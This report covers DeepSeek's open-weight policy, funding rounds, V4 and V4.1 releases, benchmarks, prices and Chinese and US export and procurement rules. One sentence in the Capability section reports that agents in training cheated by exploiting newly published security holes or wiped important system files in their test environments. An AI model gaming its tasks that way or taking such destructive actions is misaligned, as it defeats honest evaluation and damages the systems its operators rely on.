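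ByteDance's business provides a more direct answer to Liang's question about what it gains. Its chatbot Doubao has more than 157 million monthly users and has overtaken DeepSeek as China's most popular AI app, according to Sacra, which says many former DeepSeek users switched to it. Closed weights probably had little to do with that, since ByteDance has enormous reach and money for promotion. But ByteDance also sells programmers a subscription that includes DeepSeek-V4 alongside its own models. It can offer its rival's best work and keep the customer, while DeepSeek cannot do the same with Doubao. Sacra interprets this as a deliberate attempt to make models interchangeable, so that whichever company has the relationship with the developer makes the money.

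Liang had an answer for chatbots, at least. People had asked him in 2025 whether Tencent, with its huge audience, would take DeepSeek's users by offering the same open model. He said the users had stayed even though DeepSeek had spent little effort on its app. Sacra's account of people leaving for Doubao is hard to reconcile with that, although they left for a different model, not a copy of DeepSeek's.

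Despite the risks it lists, Sacra considers open weights integral to DeepSeek's business, because they make the models widely known and some of the developers who try them end up paying for the API. Li's account of Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, supports this. In late 2024 Moonshot at times spent more than 100 million yuan a month on advertising Kimi, and many of the people it attracted soon stopped using it. Then R1 made DeepSeek famous with almost no advertising. R1's quality must have been a large part of the reason, so nobody can say how much of the publicity was due to the open weights.

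### What other companies do

Liang said DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start, whereas Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) was forced into it. One copy of the transcript has asterisks in place of Zhipu's name. He gave no evidence for this contrast, and the motive makes no difference to what people get when they download a model. It would matter later, because a company that opens its weights only under competitive pressure will presumably stop when the pressure eases. Zhipu still releases open models that are strong at programming, and Sacra thinks they are among the most likely to reduce DeepSeek's margins.

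Moonshot has become more open since R1. It released Kimi K2 with open weights in July 2025 and K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, a year later. It reaches American companies through hosts such as Fireworks AI, Together AI and Amazon's cloud service, which handle the servers, the billing and the customers' data. DeepSeek is happy for hosts to exist but treats them as competitors it can beat on cost, whereas Moonshot uses them as a sales channel into a market where many buyers would hesitate to send data to China.

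Alibaba publishes open Qwen models and sells access to Qwen through its API. It can afford to earn little on the models themselves, because customers who come for Qwen may also rent storage and computing power from Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek has no such second business. The open Qwen releases also don't show whether Alibaba opens its very best model, as Liang says DeepSeek will.

The same caution applies to Meta. Sacra counts Meta's Llama models among those that led people to expect that they could download capable AI, but Llama is no longer Meta's strongest line, so it is poor evidence that Meta still gives away its best models. Of these companies, Moonshot comes closest to what Liang described. It has also opened a very large model, K3, so customers would have a good reason to leave DeepSeek if DeepSeek closed its own models.

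### Investors and control

Until 2026, only Liang could lose money on his restraint. That changed when DeepSeek closed its first funding round in June, raising about 51 billion yuan. According to 刘, Liang himself put in about 20 billion, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL's group about 5 billion. The technology news site The Information (2026) reports that DeepSeek decided to raise money because it was alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos.

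The funding terms left Liang in charge. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, relaying a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify, reports that investors had to put their money into a partnership Liang manages instead of into DeepSeek itself. They received no votes and cannot sell for five years. The exception was China's national AI investment fund, which invested directly and, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, keeps its voting rights. The fund contributed just under 1 billion yuan, or roughly 0.3 percent of the company at its valuation of about 351 billion yuan. That stake is too small to decide a vote, though a state investor can also make its wishes known in other ways.

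The investors heard Liang's plans before the funding round, so they had little basis to complain afterwards that he was giving the models away.

The second funding round had resumed by early October. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) also reported the pause, which followed the leak. *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that demand had surged after DeepSeek's latest model and might bring the total to nearly twice the original target of 50 billion yuan.

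*DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek in the end raised about 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. DeepSeek wanted the extra money because top Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive, and as a cushion in case the AI boom was a bubble. The share of state money rose from 2 percent in the first round to about 27 percent. China Mobile, China Telecom and several state-backed financial companies contributed.

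Company registration records showed on 20 November that the new investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a single partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The records imply a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. Based on the published valuations, outside investors now probably own roughly a quarter of the company, including what remains of the first round but not Liang's own 20 billion. DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms of the second round, and the records do not show who votes on behalf of the partnership. Liang does if DeepSeek used the same arrangement as in June, but even if it did not, a quarter of the votes would not be enough to make him close a model.

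Some of the investors have little reason to want that anyway. The phone maker vivo, the carmaker Geely and the appliance maker Midea, which all took part in the second round, can put an open model into their own products without paying DeepSeek for each use. Tencent can do the same. If DeepSeek earned less, these companies might recover what they lost on their shares by using the model for free. Financial investors such as IDG Capital, which took part in both rounds, would not have that benefit.

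The pressure on Liang is more likely to come from the amount of money DeepSeek is raising. The second round alone brought in almost 16 times its annualised revenue in September. DeepSeek may well have to raise more, and new investors can decline if they dislike how it makes money. It has hired CITIC Securities, whose group also invested in the second round, to prepare a stock-market listing in Shanghai. A listing would eventually give the early investors a way to sell, and it would bring in shareholders who had not heard the four-hour talk on restraint.

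In May, one of the investors asked Liang how he would balance research against the stock market. He said he wanted both, and that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling its API, which might be enough to support a listed company. DeepSeek would then depend on a single product that other companies could also sell, because the model weights are open.

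## What DeepSeek has released since July and how it compares with Western models

Anyone can download V4.1-Flash-1017, the best model DeepSeek currently sells. DeepSeek released it on its website, app and API on 17 October 2026 and posted the weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar Chinese site (DeepSeek, 2026). The licence is again MIT, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* (杨, 2026). Since the leak, DeepSeek has therefore done what Liang told the investors it probably would. But V4.1-Flash is the small model of its generation, and DeepSeek has not yet released the large one, V4.1-Pro.

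### The releases

DeepSeek spent the summer finishing the two V4 models it had previewed in April. The final V4-Flash reached the API on 31 July as a public beta. It was much better than the preview at agent tasks, which take many steps and require tools such as a command line. It solved 82.7 percent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 61.8 percent for the preview, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek's *Change Log* puts the new model's agent results far above those of the V4-Pro preview, which is more than five times its size. The chipmaker Nvidia was offering the new V4-Flash on its own servers by 13 August, and NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 flash 0731* lists its licence as MIT.

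The final V4-Pro followed on 13 August. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists it as an open-weight model under the same licence. Eight days later, DeepSeek released an experimental V4-Flash that could also read images, the subject of Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026). V4.1-Flash replaced it less than three weeks later.

| Model | Number of weights | Weights used per token | Licence | Hosted launch | Weights available |
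|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash-0731 | 284 billion | 13 billion | MIT | 31 July | by 13 August |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT | 13 August | August |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | MIT | 10 September | 9 September |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | MIT | 17 October | 17 October |

V4.1-Flash was a new design, which DeepSeek (2026) introduced as the smallest model in a new family after a two-day closed test (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*). DeepSeek offers the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. vLLM's guide to running the model with its free software, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, dates the weights to 9 September, a day before the hosted launch. Time zones may explain the difference, since Franzen (2026), writing on 10 September Pacific time in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with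 $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, says DeepSeek launched the model "last night".

V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many weights as V4-Flash and about a third as many as V4-Pro, DeepSeek's flagship. It scored higher than V4-Pro in DeepSeek's tests, so DeepSeek retired V4-Pro. Since 14 September, DeepSeek has sent every API request for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash and charged the lower Flash price. Customers who preferred V4-Pro have to use another host or run the weights themselves. Comparisons of DeepSeek's V4-Pro price with other hosts' prices are therefore out of date.

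V4.1-Flash uses half as many weights to read a token as to write one, which suits agents because they read far more than they write. It also needs less memory than V4-Flash for its KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save a language model from reprocessing earlier text at each step. The cache takes up 890 bytes per token, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. A million tokens, the longest text the model accepts, therefore take up 890 megabytes. At the rate of DeepSeek's first model, from 2023, they would have taken up about 390 gigabytes.

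The October update kept the same size and API price. vLLM's guide calls it a minor update and recommends it over the September version. DeepSeek trained the update, partly on the model's own feedback, to build whole projects, such as a racing game, from a very short request. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) quotes the company as promising shorter outputs, which save money for customers, who pay by the token.

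With the October update, DeepSeek opened its web search to all developers as a paid service. On 13 November it completed a set of paid services for chatbot developers, which also includes file input, speech recognition and a safety check, all running on DeepSeek's servers. Someone who downloads V4.1-Flash gets the model that paying customers use but has to find a search engine elsewhere, so the open weights now make up a smaller part of what DeepSeek sells.

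### V4.1-Pro

When DeepSeek retired V4-Pro, it said the arrangement would last until V4.1-Pro launched, but gave no date. In late November, DeepSeek (2026) still listed no model newer than V4.1-Flash-1017.

Reports that V4.1-Pro is close to release rest on weak evidence. On 8 November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had begun testing the model on some users. A developer had rerun a private set of 50 tasks, and the model then served as V4-Pro solved 32 of them, up from 24 for the August version. But DeepSeek had been redirecting V4-Pro requests on its API to V4.1-Flash for almost two months by then, so the developer may have measured V4.1-Flash. The article also relayed hopes of a release within the following week, but DeepSeek did not release V4.1-Pro that week.

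If DeepSeek tested V4.1-Pro on live users for a few days, it only repeated what it did with V4.1-Flash in September. A trial lasting months would be hard to reconcile with Liang's remark that DeepSeek will not deploy a better model than the one it releases openly. V4.1-Pro will presumably also be the first large model covered by the December policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the policy requires documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin before DeepSeek openly releases a model in the highest risk tier.

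### DeepInfer

On 20 October, DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, the program it uses to run its models in its own service, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026). Serving a large model to many people at once requires software that spreads the weights over many chips, groups requests to keep the chips busy, and tracks the cache for every conversation. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think DeepInfer is probably far more efficient for DeepSeek's models than free programs such as vLLM. They add that the top labs all have better inference software than the public does, and that this is the first time one of them has shared it.

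On 2 December DeepSeek open-sourced a version of its software for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. 钟新龙, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, explains how it works in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). Much of the saving comes from a cache that many machines share, so that one server can reuse what another has already computed. The software also prepares the next batch of requests while the chips process the current one, whereas in older programs the chips may sit idle while an ordinary processor decides what they should do next. DeepSeek also adapted the calculations, memory access and traffic between chips to the Ascend hardware, since code written for another company's chips would not make full use of it.

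DeepSeek measured the Ascend version on real traffic for V4.1-Flash. The average request contained 98,400 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The median time to the first token was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at 137.9 tokens a second. The cache covered 97.2 percent of the input.

The short wait depends heavily on the cache. At a hit rate of 97.2 percent, the chips process only about 2,800 of the 98,400 tokens in an average request. At 80 percent, they would process about 19,700, seven times as many. DeepSeek gets such a high rate because agents repeatedly send nearly the same text. A host whose customers mostly ask short, unrelated questions would benefit less from the same code.

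DeepSeek has also not yet fully published three parts of the system, according to 钟: the shared cache, the software that divides reading and writing between different groups of chips, and the software that balances the load between copies of the model. The 97.2 percent depends on the shared cache, so another company that installs the Ascend code cannot expect to match DeepSeek's costs.

Even so, DeepInfer weakens the business case Liang made in May. In his example, another host's costs were 20 times DeepSeek's and the price was six times DeepSeek's costs, so the host would have to cut its costs by 70 percent to break even. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek's gross margin with DeepInfer is as high as 90 percent, which would put its price at ten times its costs. The host would then only have to halve its costs, which better software could plausibly achieve. Brand and Lambert expect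 hosts to adopt DeepInfer quickly and either lower their prices or keep the savings.

The more DeepSeek charges above its costs, the more it loses by sharing the software. At a modest margin it can probably absorb the loss, because it still has the unpublished parts, engineers who know the system, and enough traffic to keep its chips and caches in use. Scale also limits competition. When V4.1-Flash came out, DeepSeek invited companies planning to run it on 2,000 GPUs with a storage cluster to get in touch, but few hosts operate on that scale for a single model.

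At a conference in November, DeepSeek research engineer Gao Xi explained why the company shares its work. Gao said the opponent in AI is "the passing time", not other model developers, and that whoever finds a better method should publish it at once so that AGI arrives sooner. The Ascend version also has a more immediate use. Zhong expects that if more inference moves to Chinese chips, companies can use some of their scarce high-end chips, which DeepSeek is short of, for research instead.

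### Capability

DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The three were nearly level on DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering test, where V4.1-Flash scored 74.2, Opus 5 74.0 and Sol 73.0. V4.1-Flash was well behind Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (36.8 to 56.3), and on ProgramBench (20.3 to 37.0). It also trailed both American models on Terminal-Bench 3.0. 刘 notes a remaining gap on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and DeepSeek concedes that the best closed models are better at reading complicated images.

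V4.1-Flash did best in cybersecurity. It scored 88.1 on CyberGym, ahead of every rival with a listed score and up from 76.7 for the July version of V4-Flash. The Next Web, citing DeepSeek's technical report, writes that agents sometimes cheated during training by exploiting newly published security holes, or wiped important system files in their test environments. The CyberGym result matters for future releases because the December policy classifies a model separately for each kind of danger, including cyberattacks. A model that trails American models on academic questions could still be at the frontier in cybersecurity, and that could determine whether DeepSeek may release it openly.

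DeepSeek's testing methods may slightly raise its models' coding scores. It ran the July model's coding tests in its own agent program, DeepSeek Harness, and 刘 reports that V4.1-Flash was specially trained for that program's various settings. However, DeepSeek used another program, mini-swe-v2, for the October update's DeepSWE results.

Outside rankings place DeepSeek among the best open models, but not first. The July V4-Flash entered seventh overall and third among open-weight models in CodeArena WebDev, where developers choose the better of two models' attempts at the same web page. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, was the highest open model in Artificial Analysis' ranking when Brand and Lambert wrote on 20 October. In September, Franzen concluded from early outside results that V4.1-Flash's strength was performance for the price, with no clear lead in intelligence.

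Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. DeepSeek's tie with Opus 5 on one coding test in September therefore does not show that it matches the best Western models in December. If DeepSeek has a model that can compete with the newer ones, it is presumably V4.1-Pro.

### The computing gap

Liang blamed the gap with American AI on computing power, and 李 and 温 give the figures behind that view. He said the largest models use about 800 billion weights at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use a few tens of billions. V4-Pro uses 49 billion, about a sixteenth of his figure for the largest models, and V4.1-Flash uses a fiftieth of that figure when generating text. The 800 billion is Liang's estimate, since American labs do not usually publish these numbers.

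He estimated that training a model of that size would take 50,000 GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, not counting research. He said the 50 billion yuan DeepSeek was then raising would not cover the training, and that even if DeepSeek could train the model, it could not afford to run it. DeepSeek has since raised about twice as much again, but chips have become more expensive.

DeepSeek based the size of its models on what its chips could train. Liang said he had never reached the point where making a model bigger stops improving it, and that talk of such a limit came from Silicon Valley, which has the computing power to look for it. More efficient computation lets DeepSeek train larger models on the same chips, as well as lower its prices. V4.1-Flash fits this approach, since DeepSeek says it designed the new family to scale up to larger models.

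The September scores are roughly what one would expect from a much smaller model trained very well for particular kinds of work. Such a model can match a larger one at repairing software and still do worse on questions about biology or mathematics. This explanation is only a guess, because the models also differ in their training data.

Liang told the investors that Anthropic's lead in coding agents was not very large and would soon disappear. Four months later, in September, V4.1-Flash matched Opus 5 on DeepSWE but was far behind it on ProgramBench, so his prediction held on only one of the two tests. Anthropic has made further progress since then.

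### Price

In quiet hours, V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million new input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens, and $0.003 per million cached input tokens. Prices double in busy hours. The monthly workload in Token Monopoly's comparison, 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens, would cost $40.50 in quiet hours and $81 in busy ones, even with nothing cached. V4-Pro, which DeepSeek considers the weaker model, cost $91 for that workload before the August price increase. DeepSeek thus reversed the increase within a month for customers willing to switch models, and Liang's restraint looks more credible than it did in August.

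Customers can now buy cheap tokens from an American company too. On 30 July, the day before the final V4-Flash came out, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. At those rates, the same workload would cost $66 without any discount for cached text, which is between DeepSeek's off-peak and peak prices. DeepSeek compared itself with a different OpenAI model, so this compares token prices, not the cost of equally good work.

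DeepSeek's price for cached text is more unusual. If 97.2 percent of the input is in the cache, as on the Ascend servers, a million tokens of input cost about 0.7 cents in quiet hours, compared with 15 cents if none of it is cached. A programmer whose agent rereads the same files all afternoon therefore pays very little for it. Cached text still accounts for about two-fifths of the input bill, which helps explain why DeepSeek put so much work into shrinking the cache.

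The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. A model with five times the price per token costs no more per task if it uses a fifth as many tokens. Brand and Lambert describe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the most economical with tokens in their comparison, which offsets some of DeepSeek's price advantage. But DeepSeek dominates when they compare DeepSWE scores with cost per task, so V4.1-Flash is cheap per task as well as per token, at least for software engineering.

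Liang had told the investors that China makes many goods that hardly differ from American ones except in price, and that AI might become another.

### Use

It is harder to tell how many people have switched to DeepSeek. Model marketplaces publish token counts, and DeepSeek's models handled 17.3 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in early August. But that count covers only requests sent through OpenRouter. It excludes people who use DeepSeek's app, companies that connect directly to its API, and everyone who runs the weights on their own machines. It also excludes much of the use of American models, including everyone who uses ChatGPT in its own app and every company that buys directly from Anthropic. A model's share on OpenRouter mostly reflects the choices of developers who like to switch between models and who probably care more than most about price.

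Tokens are also an odd measure of use. One person using an agent can generate as many tokens as a large number of people chatting. In the average request, DeepSeek's Ascend servers processed about 36 tokens for every new one. The count can also fall when a model improves. V4.1-Flash-1017 gives shorter answers than the September version, so customers who give it the same work will appear to be using it less.

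According to DeepSeek figures reported by Li, DeepSeek Harness had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November, by API count, and outside developers had written about 35,000 plug-ins for it. DeepSeek also says its search engine handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. These figures suggest a large business, but they don't measure how many users previously paid an American company.

Some of the clearest effects have been in China. On the day V4.1-Flash came out, shares in MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese model makers, fell by more than 8 percent in Hong Kong, and Alibaba's fell by more than 2 percent. Tencent has its own models but offered V4.1-Flash in its coding tools WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy from the first day. Its AI team commented that open source beats proprietary (开源胜过私有), according to 刘, though Tencent is a large investor in DeepSeek and so not a neutral judge. The release may also have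 affected American companies, which had been cutting prices over the summer, but describing the model only as "a challenge to Western rivals" is incomplete because it also worried investors in Chinese ones.

### Western open-weight models

American companies also offer open models. In October the start-up Reflection released Beam 1.0, which has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion per token, making it close in size to V4.1-Flash. Its Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as MIT. Brand and Lambert call Beam the strongest American open model under such a licence. Only GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens in their comparison, though they do not think Beam is the most intelligent open model available.

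Nvidia added a 120-billion-weight model to its Nemotron family that can run on a powerful laptop. Nvidia also publishes most of its training data and a detailed technical report, which makes Nemotron much closer to open source in the strict sense than any DeepSeek model. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, released a smaller model called Clef that sorts inputs into categories and gives a probability for each.

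These models matter most to customers who want open weights but hesitate to use a Chinese supplier. Until now such customers could have an American host run DeepSeek's weights. Beam gives them an American model of similar size under a similar licence, although DeepSeek is still cheaper for coding. If DeepSeek closed its best model, these customers could switch to an American one, which gives Liang another reason to keep it open.

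DeepSeek's models also contribute to Western ones. Brand and Lambert point out that Nvidia has long relied heavily on them in training Nemotron, a use DeepSeek's licence has explicitly allowed since R1.

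## Chinese and US government limits on DeepSeek's models

Liang told the investors that he intended to keep DeepSeek's top models open source, but he can no longer make that decision alone. Since October 2026, DeepSeek has had to register some releases with the Chinese government, which plans to require a licence for them. The US government has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and limits the chips DeepSeek can buy to train its next model.

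### China's draft export rules

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries want to ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

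According to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗, the draft restricts a large model if it meets any of three criteria: its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, it has at least 2 trillion weights, or its abilities rank among the top ten in the world. The draft also restricts models that learned from "important data" and bans the export of those that learned from "core data", two Chinese legal categories for sensitive data. These data rules apply to models of any size, as 玉渊谭天 (2026), a commentary account of the state broadcaster, explains in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*.

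DeepSeek's released models are below both numerical limits. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and V4.1-Flash has about a third as many. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per token for each weight in use. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights at a time and was trained on about 32 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 9.4 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the training limit. This estimate leaves out the later stages of training, but they would have to be several times larger than the initial training to reach the limit.

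The remaining criterion is a top-ten ranking, which 荣 thinks V4-Pro met. It is vaguer than the other two, because a model can be seventh in one ranking and much lower in another, and 荣 names no official list. It is also relative to other models, so however good AI becomes, the top ten will include the best Chinese models as long as China keeps up, and those are the models Liang was talking about.

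V4.1-Pro may exceed the size limit too. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many weights as V4-Flash, and if DeepSeek keeps that ratio for V4.1, V4.1-Pro will have about 3.1 trillion. This is only a guess, but Moonshot's K3 already has 2.8 trillion.

The draft would also restrict the export of techniques for finding software vulnerabilities with AI and ban the export of techniques for generating malicious code. V4.1-Flash did best in cybersecurity, but it is a general-purpose model, and it is unclear whether being good at finding vulnerabilities would bring it under either rule.

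The new restrictions are still a proposal. The public could comment until 15 November, and the licence requirement will start only when the ministries adopt the revised catalogue and put it into force. However, since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and this includes exports they had begun but not finished.

### How automatic approval would work

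The draft exempts technology that has entered the "public domain" (公共领域) through open source or academic papers. The phrase here means publicly available, since DeepSeek still holds the copyright in V4 and licenses it under MIT terms. V4 and V4.1-Flash would therefore need no licence. 荣 expects the same for the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, but not for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and over the size limit.

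A model that DeepSeek has not yet published would need a licence if it met one of the criteria. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promised in an interview that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation", and described the result as 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". The state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻 (2026), published the interview as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports an exemption for past open releases and automatic licences for future ones.

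DeepSeek would have to file a report before posting the weights, and could post them as soon as it had the licence. The spokesperson said the process would "basically" (基本) be immediate, but did not give a deadline or say on what grounds the ministry could refuse. The automatic licence presumably would not cover a model trained on core data. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told 玉渊谭天 that companies may not export prohibited technologies at all.

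The registration now in force requires no approval. Companies must list the exporter, recipient, destination country, purpose and price on the form. That suits a sale better than a free download, which has no particular recipient or price. But the ministry's list of exports that companies must register includes licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and the MIT licence permits such use by anyone who downloads the model.

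玉渊谭天 reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered smoothly and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. It did not name the releases, but DeepSeek had published V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October and DeepInfer on 20 October. If it registered either of them first, registration took a few days at most. The state broadcaster has an interest in making the new rules look easy to follow, but the release dates support its account.

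### A lever over open models, or a guard against sales

People outside the ministries cannot be sure how they intend to use the licences. Some investors and foreign policy researchers wondered whether China was ending AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as part of an effort to limit transfers of technology Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. On that reading, the ministry is creating a control that it could later apply to open models.

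The other explanation is the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that became famous in 2025 for an AI agent. According to 荣, it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 they prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had criticised such moves as 洗澡式出海 ("bath-style expansion abroad"), meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origins to go abroad.

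Most of the registration rules closely fit the Manus case, since they cover transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes that put a technology's owner under foreign control. Selling a company abroad gives one foreign buyer the technology and the people who made it. A government worried about another sale like that of Manus has little reason to stop DeepSeek from posting weights, which gives everyone the same files and leaves the team in China.

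The ministries exempted past open releases, but they require a licence for future ones and promise to grant it automatically. If they were worried only about sales, they could have exempted future releases too. Whatever they intend now, they could later slow down licensing without writing a new law.

The proposal could also make closed models more attractive. According to the ministry's spokesperson, companies would not need a licence to sell access through an API or an app, however capable the model. They would need one to install a restricted model on servers abroad, though automatic approval would be available in some cases, such as when a company uses its own overseas cloud. If the ministry delayed a licence for V4.1-Pro, DeepSeek could still sell the model to customers abroad through its API but could not publish the weights, despite Liang's remark about deployment.

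For now, the evidence favours the view that Beijing will let DeepSeek keep releasing its models openly. DeepSeek has continued to publish, including its inference software for Huawei chips on 2 December, which an article in a state newspaper praised. Chinese open models are also popular abroad, and Beijing would lose some influence there if it blocked them. It may be less willing to allow the open release of a Chinese model that leads the world, because it would have more to lose by sharing it.

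### The ministry's reasons and the objections

The ministry justifies the proposal mainly on safety grounds. Its spokesperson said that AI which writes malicious code could be used against power grids, defence systems or government networks, and would be dangerous in the hands of criminals or other groups outside state control. The spokesperson added that other major economies control such technologies. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry also said that the revision is routine and targets no particular country.

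The safety argument justifies the controls on hacking tools better than it justifies the automatic licence for open models. Automatic approval does nothing to stop people from misusing a dangerous model, and the licence only adds paperwork for a harmless one. The licence would make sense as a safety measure if officials examined some applications closely, but then it would not be automatic.

Companies have a more practical concern about knowing what the rules require. Lawyers who discussed the draft told 玉渊谭天 that the ministries had taken up many of the companies' suggestions and that they were now waiting for clearer instructions. Until those come, DeepSeek has to judge for itself whether a release needs registration.

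玉渊谭天 contrasts the Chinese proposal with an American plan of January 2025 that would have controlled chips and some model weights based on their destination country. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because the American plan, which the Trump administration has since dropped, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempted openly published weights.

### The Homeland Security order

The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, though agencies can ask for exceptions. The order is dated 24 July 2026 but became public only in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) describes the official notice, which appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October.

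The order is based on a 2018 law that set up a council to look for security risks among the government's suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that under the law, Homeland Security can act on the council's advice by excluding a supplier from civilian agencies, the Defense Department can do so for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence can do so for intelligence agencies. The July order therefore doesn't bind the Pentagon or the CIA. It also doesn't cover the civilian agencies' own national security systems.

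It does not bind private citizens or ordinary businesses either. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that private computers and personal use are unaffected. An American company can still run V4.1-Flash for its customers, as long as it keeps the model out of what it supplies to the agencies.

That last condition may be hard to meet, because the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A chatbot that runs on V4 surely counts, even if an American company built it and hosts it in the United States. It is less clear whether the order covers a model that another developer trained with DeepSeek's help. If it does, it could exclude Nvidia's Nemotron models from civilian agencies because Nvidia used DeepSeek's models in training them, which would be an odd result for an American product.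 If the order covers only products with a DeepSeek model inside, a supplier could comply by switching to a model trained on DeepSeek's answers.

Either way, agencies will struggle to enforce it, and Udinmwen expects products from other companies to be the hardest to track. The MIT licence requires a copyright notice on copies of the model, but a company that only sells answers from its own servers doesn't distribute a copy. Its customers may never learn which model wrote the answers, so an agency would have to rely on what its suppliers disclose.

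The department's reason is the risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). That is a good reason to keep officials from typing government business into DeepSeek's app, which sends it to the company's servers, but a much weaker reason to keep an agency from running the weights on its own machine, where DeepSeek receives nothing. Downloaded weights could still be risky in other ways, for example if a model tended to write insecure code, and such faults are hard to find in 552 billion parameters. But that would be a reason to test the model, as a careful agency would also do with an American one.

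China's foreign ministry rejected the security argument and accused Washington of politicising trade and technology, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026).

### The blacklist and the chips

The US government has considered a tougher measure, which is to put DeepSeek on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not send goods, software or technology to without a licence. In 2025 a committee of officials from five departments approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT (a memory-chip maker) and more than 100 other Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the Trump administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The news came from Reuters, which cited two people familiar with the matter.

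The US considered listing DeepSeek because it had allegedly helped China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). The decision to wait had more to do with trade than with doubt about that allegation. One of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies, according to *“美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企”* (齐, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site 观察者网. By June, the department had not added anyone to the list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than ten years.

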